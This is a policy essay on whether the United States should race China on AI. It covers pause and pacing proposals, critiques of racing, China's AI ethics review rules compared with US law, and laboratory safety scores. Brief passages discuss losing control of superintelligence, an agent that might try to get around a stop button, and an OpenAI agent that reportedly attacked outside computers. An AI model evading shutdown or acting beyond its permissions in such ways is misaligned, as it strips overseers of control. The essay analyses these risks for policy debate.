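Another reader of StanislavKrym's post explained why a frightened company might still keep going. In the reader's example, things have an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does, so Anthropic would make disaster more likely by stopping alone. This is the argument for racing China, applied to OpenAI. It is sound if the numbers are right, but staff at every laboratory can persuade themselves that their own company has the better odds.

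### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman endorsed the September essay the day it appeared. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators too.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could pass one limit and move towards the next. Amodei's waiting periods restrict how quickly a company can use one model to build another, while OpenAI's limits would restrict how capable a model could be, however long it took to build.

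Such a limit needs a numerical measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and can improve its performance on tasks without improving its text prediction. Kaplan nevertheless offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

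A better measure would not bring China in. The limits would bind only the laboratories that accepted them, and if Chinese companies stayed out, OpenAI would have to decide at each limit whether to wait while they passed it. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, that should hold even if a Chinese laboratory were about to build one, but the promise would then be very hard to keep.

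### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project supports the evaluators, the risk assessments and the waiting periods. Its main objection is that a domestic slowdown would be much too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

Suppose it takes five years to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, and the United States is one year ahead of China. If American companies used the whole lead for safety work, they would still need four more years when China caught up. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but they would have to make it five times as long. Under these assumptions, the United States cannot gain enough time by itself and needs an agreement with China to get the rest.

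Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Neither estimate rests on experience, because nobody has yet aligned one. The two disagree more about how hard alignment is than about China. If Amodei is right about alignment, a slowdown no longer than the American lead allows might be nearly enough.

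The group prefers an early pause because its estimate is longer. If the missing years have to come from an agreement, Beijing has to take the request to slow down seriously, and it can easily ignore American diplomats whose own companies are speeding up. A pause makes the request more persuasive because the United States gives something up, though Chinese leaders could prolong the talks while their laboratories caught up.

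Amodei would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects constant disputes over its use, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Enforcing the cap would require officials to count chips and hours, which is tedious but easier than deciding whether a new model is safe.

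### An international halt

PauseAI and Yudkowsky want frontier development to stop in every country. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it. If that is right, an American halt that left Chinese laboratories running would at best delay those deaths.

These advocates of slowing down propose terms that would also bind China, so the objection that China will not stop misses their proposal. A more relevant objection is that China won't sign a treaty, or will sign one and cheat. People who have drafted such a treaty accept that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

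The reply does apply to the Sanders-Casar bill and to the opening pause in the AI Futures Project's plan, neither of which would wait for China. Campaigners for a treaty could also end up with a one-sided pause they never asked for. American voters can pressure Congress but not the Chinese government, so a successful campaign might produce an American law long before a treaty.

In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for a ceiling on computing power that would come down over the years. Governments would track the sale of every advanced chip. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

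### If China refuses

| Position | What it asks for first | What the United States would do if China refused |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A slowdown no longer than the American lead, with export controls | Continue on those terms |
| Altman and Brockman | Limits on capability agreed among laboratories | Left open, since the proposal concerns laboratories |
| AI Futures Project | An American pause, then talks | Resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down |
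| PauseAI | A treaty that includes China | Not stop alone; the proposed halt depends on the treaty |
| Yudkowsky | A worldwide halt | Help enforce the halt on countries outside it, by force if necessary |

If China refused, Amodei and the AI Futures Project would give Washington similar advice, to go no faster than it must to stay ahead and to hold China back by other means. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, if the United States began with a nine-month lead and paused for four months while the talks failed, it might have only five months left to spend on safety. Under Amodei's plan it could still have all nine, but China would never have had to respond to an actual American pause.

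Yudkowsky's proposal would not reduce the American lead, because American laboratories would stop only when the others did. But enforcing it could mean bombing data centres, and China, which has nuclear weapons, would probably treat an attack on one of its data centres as the start of a war.

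## The case that a reckless rival is no reason to race

Some scholars deny that the United States should speed up even if China refuses every limit and its laboratories are careless. They accept much of what the race argument assumes about AI's power, but they think a race could leave even the winner worse off.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing on grounds of national self-interest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. A country races if its main aim in AI policy is to build AGI first. It avoids rules that might slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rival's.

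A government could decline to pause without racing in this sense, for example by requiring months of testing for every new model. The argument therefore applies more to Hegseth, who would accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, than to Bessent, who said only that America can't pause.

The usual case for racing is that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with scores for one country, of which only the order matters, and then revise the scores in three steps.

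| | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a country that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so racing is better either way. In the bottom row, a country does best by doing the same as its rival.

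But the score for holding back alone stays at 0 throughout. A country that is sure its rival will race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing scores higher in exactly the case that worries Bessent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but they note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make holding back the better choice. Whether it does depends on how much danger a second racer adds to what the first has already created, which formal models of racing are meant to work out.

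People who make this case argue mainly that no rival is certain to race, and that what the United States does affects what China does. If the United States races, China has more reason to fear domination and less reason to think mutual restraint is possible. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what China would have done if Americans had talked about AI differently.

### Falling behind, war and loss of control

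In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing exposes a country to three dangers: a rival might overtake it, the contest might cause a war, and people might lose control of the AI.

The United States could race and still fall behind, since at most one country can win. If China is not yet trying its hardest, an American sprint could also persuade it to do so.

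Racing may also help the rival catch up. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. A rival can also catch up through theft, and a company in a hurry has less time to improve its security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-equipped states.

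Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because manufacturing know-how is harder to copy than a research idea. AI depends on both manufacturing know-how and research ideas.

A more serious reply concerns AI doing AI research, which Amodei thinks has begun. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect that once AI can do most of this research, the leader's models will improve ever faster, and even a small lead, perhaps only a few months, will grow until nobody can close it.

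Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to slow this process. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a very advanced AI might easily defeat today's AI but not a rival's AI that is only one step behind, so a country might have to be fifteen steps ahead. They also think that such rapid progress would make it more likely that no government controls the result. If the dominance doctrine is right, winning is worth far more than they suppose, but only to a winner that can control its AI.

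Racing could also lead to war. As AI speeds up fighting, governments may hand it decisions that officers no longer have time to make, perhaps even whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Governments would also find it harder to judge each other's strength, because they can count missile silos by satellite but can't measure a model's capability that way. Two countries might therefore both enter a war expecting to win. And a country that expected AI to help a rival find its missile submarines might be tempted to strike before that happened.

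Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a country would strike first. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear power would be a desperate act. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI.

A supporter of racing could reply that any sudden shift in power is dangerous. If America held back and China pulled far ahead, Washington would be the one tempted to strike. The risk of war therefore counts against a race, but it supports American restraint only if China slows down as well.

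Loss of control could ruin the winner along with everyone else. Building AI is quicker and easier without regard for safety, so a race favours developers who skip safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaced it, and would learn less about how to make it safe. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, and these tests are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails.

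Fear of a rival can make the risks of racing seem acceptable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and write that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and put extra work into alignment, much as Amodei now proposes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Their objection applies to only one government, but a lead adds no safety if the country that holds it never slows down.

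Supporters of racing also say researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true for technical problems. But preventing misuse, passing laws and persuading the loser of a race not to start a war are political tasks, and a better model will not speed up a legislature or a treaty negotiation much.

### Safety work that needs no treaty

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with China. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for controlling AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similarly, an American laboratory that found a reliable way to catch models deceiving their testers could publish it without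 waiting for an agreement with China and without stopping training of its own models.

When many countries can build something dangerous, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. But only one country has to find a solution before others can copy it. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about lasting limits on capability, because better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

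A reckless rival might not use the safety methods it received, however. A laboratory that cares only about winning will leave out any method that slows training. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also help a government improve its weapons or surveillance. Permissive action links were easier to give away because they did not make Soviet missiles more accurate.

Joint measures could change a rival's incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour agreements with verification and penalties that would put the careless developer at a disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

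Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project close to superintelligence. This could slow everyone down without a treaty. But if data centres became too secure for hackers to damage, the powers would have to threaten missile strikes instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether that would carry a higher risk of nuclear escalation than a race.

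### Weaker rules in both countries

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that officials in each country point to the other as a reason to go easy on their own companies.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, David Sacks said that President Biden's order on AI safety had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI.

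Invoking the race in one country can also weaken supporters of safety in the other. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, at about the time of an AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect Abiri has in mind.

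China and the United States have not loosened their rules equally. Abiri acknowledges that China kept its content rules and security assessments, and that the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. China may also have relaxed its draft rules mainly to help its own industry, regardless of what the United States was doing. Chinese officials make these decisions in private, so Abiri has to infer their motives from public statements and successive drafts of the rules.

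Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and arriving first makes a country safer. Abiri doubts that leads last, citing a public ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These figures are old, and they could also support the case for racing, because when the gap is small even a short delay could let China overtake the United States. Abiri could answer that China would not keep its lead for long either, which is reassuring unless a brief lead is enough to win a war or set off runaway progress.

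Abiri uses drug approval to argue that rules need not cause long delays. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after later reforms. Abiri attributes the drop to clear procedures, fixed deadlines and enough money to meet them. But ten months is within the range of Amodei's estimate of the American lead, so a review of that length for each frontier model could use up the lead.

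Abiri's argument about security is stronger. Being ahead of China does nothing to stop a terrorist from using an American model to help design a dangerous virus, but testing models before release or screening orders for synthetic DNA might. Labels recording where an image came from would help expose fakes like the picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly sent share prices down in May 2023, but Abiri found that AI companies had rarely introduced the labels they promised.

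These measures would take little time away from training new models, so they are a good answer to politicians who oppose all AI rules because of the race. They do not answer someone who opposes a pause, because a pause is meant to delay training. American rules on testing models also would not stop a terrorist who can download an equally capable Chinese model, although an American supplier could still refuse the terrorist's order for DNA.

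### Who promotes the race

Some critics of racing also doubt that there is a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric around AI competition, as concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies with something to gain.

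In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

Since then, companies have often brought up China when lawmakers proposed rules. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose head campaigned against state AI laws. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright limits on training data. Abiri notes that Google called AI a global competition in its own comments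 and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

Military suppliers have used the argument to ask for money. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

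Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race with China, and each recommends the policy that suits it. Anthropic says America must stop selling advanced chips to China to win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

This is good evidence that companies find the race argument useful, but it does not show that the argument is false. A shipyard that lobbies for a bigger navy profits from every report of enemy battleships, and those reports may still be true. A company's financial interest is a reason to check what it says about China against what China does. Not every warning came from a company, either. Groen was running a Pentagon office when he gave his.

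The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has close links with Anthropic. The article's writer also co-wrote the study that much of the article is based on.

### A rival that follows without racing

Chinese policy provides the better evidence against the race story. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, which focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government also had not gathered the country's computing power into one national project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards it.

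A government's silence may also hide its intent. The United States did not announce its atomic bomb project until it had dropped a bomb on Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". A secret programme would need a great many chips, which are harder to hide than a plan. But a government can also change its mind. China's leaders might come to see superintelligence as a weapon, perhaps within a week of an American breakthrough, and they could then redirect companies that already had the researchers and data centres.

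The objection to a pause works even if Beijing never decides to race. A Chinese company that stays a few months behind the leaders, learning from their papers and distilling their models, could overtake them during a long American pause just by continuing its work.

But a follower of this kind depends on the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because the follower can distil the leader's models. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would soon run out of new models to copy and would have to make the next discoveries themselves. They would probably slow down as they drew level, and the more they had relied on copying, the more they would slow.

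## Do Chinese rules require ethics review of AI research?

Chinese rules require ethics review of AI projects that may pose ethical risks. Universities, research institutes and companies have had to send such projects to an ethics committee since December 2023, and in spring 2026 the government added more detailed rules specifically for AI. The United States has no equivalent. Premise (1) of the race argument, that foreign programmes skip ethics review, is therefore wrong about Chinese law, though it could still be right about Chinese practice because the authorities have only begun to apply the AI rules.

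### From policy to regulation

The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the policy together in March 2022, a little over three years after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The policy, translated by CSET as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), concedes that China's system of research ethics is incomplete. It requires organisations working in AI, the life sciences and medicine to set up ethics committees, and it calls for a list of high-risk research.

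This was an instruction to officials about what system to build, and a company could not easily breach it. The 2021 draft was called "Guiding Opinions", but the published version was called only "Opinions", a title that CSET's translator explains carries less authority.

The science ministry and nine other bodies turned the policy into a procedure in the Trial Measures of 2023, which took effect on 1 December that year. The measures are binding, though "Trial" means that the government expects to revise them. According to CSET's translation, they cover research on people and on laboratory animals, as well as other work that may create risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Most AI research falls into this last category because training a model rarely involves experiments on people or animals.

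In 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued rules specifically for AI. The Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives the date of issue as 20 March, and the ministry published the rules in early April. They took effect immediately. The 2023 measures still apply to anything the new rules don't cover.

### How a project gets approved

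Under the 2023 measures, an organisation that works on AI needs its own ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas, and the AI measures keep this test. A company without a committee must send its project to an outside service centre for review, according to the English translation of the AI measures in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

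Chinese rules require ethics review only for AI projects that may raise ethical problems concerning human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, so a lot of AI research doesn't need it. A program that schedules factory machines, for example, might raise none of these problems. Researchers make the first assessment themselves, using methods their ethics committee has set, so a team that wrongly concludes its project is harmless may never apply for review.

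A committee has at least seven members, and they must include experts in AI, ethics and law as well as people from outside the organisation. The head of the project sends them three things:

- a plan, which covers the funding, the algorithm, where the data comes from, how the team will test the system and who will use it;
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures to prevent them and a plan for emergencies;
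- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision. The committee can invite outside experts to advise it, but they have no vote. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee must approve the project, refuse it, or tell the team to revise and resubmit it. It can extend the deadline for complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven.

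Two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, or a small change to an approved plan. If either objects, the project goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. The 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to lower the standard.

After approval, the team must report any change in the risks, and the committee must review the project again, generally within 12 months. The committee can suspend or terminate the work.

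### A model that could sway public opinion

Three kinds of AI project need a second review by experts from outside the organisation:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

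All three were already on the longer list attached to the 2023 measures, which also covers research such as altering human embryos.

Suppose a private company in Chengdu wants to build a model that writes social media posts about vaccination and learns from readers' responses which wording changes their minds. In the application for ethics review, the project head explains where the readers' data will come from and how the team will stop the model from spreading false claims.

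The committee notices that nobody at the company could stop a post once the model had written it. It sends the application back, and the team adds an editor who approves each post. The committee then approves the project, but the company still can't begin, because the model is designed to influence public opinion.

The company next applies to the department that Sichuan's government has put in charge of AI ethics. A state-owned company run from Beijing would apply to a national ministry. The department sets up a panel of at least five experts in the field, together with specialists in ethics and law. Nobody from the company's own committee may take part. The panel checks whether the committee followed the law and judged the risks reasonably, and two-thirds of its members must agree on the result. The department has 30 days to reply, and the company's committee makes the final decision based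 on the panel's opinion.

If both reviews take the full 30 days, the company waits about two months, plus the time it spends adding the editor. That wait is about as long as the shortest one Amodei has suggested putting into American law. After approval, the company must enter the project in a national register within 30 days, and the committee must check on it about every six months.

Under Article 26 of the AI measures, a company may be able to skip the panel's second review if its project already has to go through registration, filing or approval under China's rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if that process also covers ethics. In its official explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry says this is meant to lighten the burden on companies. The companies behind China's best-known chatbots already deal with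 these other rules, so some of the country's most capable models could be exempt from the second review, though the companies' own committees would still have to review them.

### What the committee has to consider

A Chinese committee can consider much more than an American one, which should not consider the long-range effects of a study's findings. Under the AI measures, it should consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. To assess fairness, for example, it should check that the developers have taken steps to prevent "algorithmic exploitation". A committee reviewing software that assigns work to delivery riders could therefore object that the software would push them to ride dangerously fast.

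The controllability heading comes close to safety oversight. The committee must consider whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the developers have an emergency plan. These checks are sensible for an AI agent that might attack outside computers, as OpenAI's agent did in July.

But the measures don't specify any tests, or any level of capability at which the checks become stricter. A committee could approve an agent because the application describes a stop button, without testing whether the agent would try to get around it. Testing that might take specialists weeks, and a committee that meets to read applications is poorly equipped to do it.

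The list of high-risk projects also fits frontier AI badly. It doesn't include training very large models, AI that helps design its successors, or models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A general-purpose model probably qualifies for the second review because it can write persuasive political posts. The panel might then focus on the model's influence over public opinion and spend very little time on its knowledge of viruses.

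### Whose ethics, and whose committee

The organisation proposing a project appoints the committee that reviews it and provides the committee's staff, office and money. The rules require the organisation to let the committee work independently, and having outside members should help with this. Even so, to reject a company's most important model, some committee members would have to rule against their own employer. If someone breaks the rules, the organisation investigates first, unless it or its leaders are under suspicion, in which case a higher authority takes over.

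American ethics boards have much the same weakness. Universities usually run their own, and commercial boards charge the organisations whose studies they review. China's expert panels at least include people the applicant did not choose, but they review only projects on the list.

Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (*AI与伦理*, 2026) that ethics committees differ widely in their ability to review research, and that researchers should not treat compliance as a formality. Liu was talking mainly about medicine, where committees have had years of practice. Committees that review AI are newer and probably less consistent.

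The government decides what counts as an ethical problem. The 2022 policy puts research ethics under the Communist Party's "centralized and unified leadership", and the AI measures list public order among the things a project might endanger. CSET's summary of the 2025 draft in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the committees' job as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

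This complicates the Chengdu example. A panel might worry that the model would manipulate readers, as an ethicist anywhere would, but also that it could help people organise a protest. The rules put both worries under one heading, and a panel chosen by a provincial government is unlikely to ignore the political one. This kind of review would also do little to prevent the surveillance that Flournoy and Amodei fear, since the government that would use the technology also supervises the review.

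Ethics review is also meant to help the AI industry. The first article of the AI measures lists the industry's healthy development as a purpose, and the ministry leading the work is responsible for promoting industry. Self-reliance in science and technology is one of the aims of the 2022 policy. Under the 2023 measures, expert panels must consider "the requirements of technology development" when they judge whether a committee assessed the risks reasonably.

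A ministry that both promotes AI and oversees its ethics review will sometimes have to choose between the two, and an official who has promised Beijing a successful AI industry has a reason to approve a doubtful project. Combining the jobs also has a benefit, because the measures include training and support for small companies, which might otherwise copy another company's risk assessment.

### Penalties and enforcement

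The 2023 measures forbid organisations from starting a project without the required approval, going beyond what the committee approved, or obtaining approval by fraud. But neither these measures nor the AI measures set fines. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European standards bodies, explains that the authorities must instead use existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

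That could make it hard to punish someone who simply skips the review. If the Chengdu company leaked its readers' data, officials could use the law on personal information. If it leaked nothing but had never applied to a committee, they would have to find an applicable provision in one of those laws. The 2022 policy also mentions stopping a project, recovering its funding and barring the people responsible from government-funded research. These penalties are a serious threat to a university laboratory, but less so to a company that pays for its own computing power.

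The authorities have started to build the ethics review system through a pilot programme, which the industry ministry announced in May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that it would begin in regions that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* adds that the programme would run from 1 June to 30 November, with each province nominating one or two cities. The cities were to review real projects and help write technical standards, and the provinces were to carry out at least three expert reviews.

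At a press conference in August, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology confirmed that several cities were taking part in AI ethics reviews (Jiang, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). That month, a research institute under the ministry was still preparing to open its own review centre, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026).

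Three expert reviews in six months is a very low target for a province with a large AI industry. It suggests that officials were still learning how to run the panels months after the rules took effect. Cities that did well could expect public recognition and better access to government funding, so they had a reason to report successes.

Other parts of the plan have moved slowly too. The 2022 policy called for a national society for science and technology ethics. The China Association for Science and Technology announced the society's registration on 27 November 2026, more than four and a half years later (*中国科技伦理学会登记成立*, 2026).

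China enforces some of its AI rules. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement became stricter during the year, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content and by new rules for particular industries. This shows that the authorities can make companies comply when they want to, but not whether they have enforced ethics review. A missing label is also much easier to spot than a missing review, because anyone who sees the picture or video can check. Better evidence that ethics review is enforced would be a case in which a panel refused an important model and the company gave it up.

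### Military and classified research

The science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's military, was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 measures. But the covering notice in the science ministry's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) is addressed to provincial departments, State Council departments and "relevant units", and does not specify whether those include military laboratories.

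The measures are just as vague about secret research. They state that organisations should handle matters involving national security and state secrets properly and according to law, which neither exempts secret research from review nor specifies who would review it. The provisions for expert panels refer only to provincial departments and State Council ministries, neither of which has authority over China's military.

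The AI measures of 2026 are even less informative about military work, because no military body helped to issue them and no article mentions defence or classified work. Their general wording could cover a university or private company developing AI for China's armed forces, but another regulation might put that work under separate rules. These texts therefore don't support a confident claim that Chinese military AI is subject to ethics review or exempt from it, and they don't show that any Chinese autonomous weapon has passed such a review.

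The AI measures also apply only to work done inside China. If engineers in Chengdu trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, their company could argue that some of the work fell outside the rules, though designing and testing the model in Chengdu would presumably still be covered.

### What American law requires

The US federal regulations on human subjects, known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted them, cover only research that a federal agency carries out or supports. A human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with or intervene on, or whose identifiable private information they use. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

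If a university used a federal grant to study whether a chatbot helps people with depression, it would need to send the study to a review board. Training the chatbot usually doesn't require this review, because the company pays for the work itself and its engineers don't interact with the millions of people whose public writing they collect. Some of that writing may contain personal information, but a private company's use of it doesn't by itself make the Common Rule apply.

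For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether this would affect their emotions. Two researchers then at Cornell University published the results with a Facebook employee in 2014. Cornell said its review board had not treated the project as its responsibility, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, and neither would an American company that built the vaccination model from the Chengdu example.

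The US Defense Department has adopted the Common Rule, so a study that tests an AI system on soldiers may need ethics approval. But the rule does not count authorised operational activities in support of defence or intelligence as research, and it does not cover weapons development that involves no human subjects. Neither country's law therefore clearly requires an ethics committee to approve the development of an autonomous weapon.

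American laws on frontier AI concern safety oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

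None of these laws requires an ethics committee or makes a company seek permission before training a model. The company writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for failing to publish the plan or breaking its promises. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it might embarrass itself but would not break the law.

| | China's ethics measures | US Common Rule | US state frontier laws |
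|---|---|---|---|
| AI work covered | Research and development that may pose ethical risks | Federally supported research on people | Frontier models from large developers |
| Who checks it | The organisation's committee or a service centre, then outside experts for listed projects | A review board | Mainly the developer; also independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Approval needed before work starts | Yes | Yes | No |
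| Main penalty | Whatever other laws allow | Loss of federal support | Fines |

China's written rules are broader, and a Chinese company may need approval for a project that an American company could start without it. But American developers have more precise duties on catastrophic risk, and US state laws set fines for neglecting them.

The law also creates a problem for premise (2), that skipping ethics review makes a programme faster. If that premise is true, American companies should have the advantage, because most of their model training needs no ethics review.

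## What Chinese, American and military programmes do in practice

Chinese laboratories disclose less about safety than the leading American ones, and outsiders who test their models have mostly found weaker safeguards. But some Western companies do no better, and the best-documented accidents of 2026 involved American models. Outsiders know far less about how any country's armed forces use AI.

### What the laboratories publish

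The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In June, seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, the Beijing dean Sanders had invited to his event on AI.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
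|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
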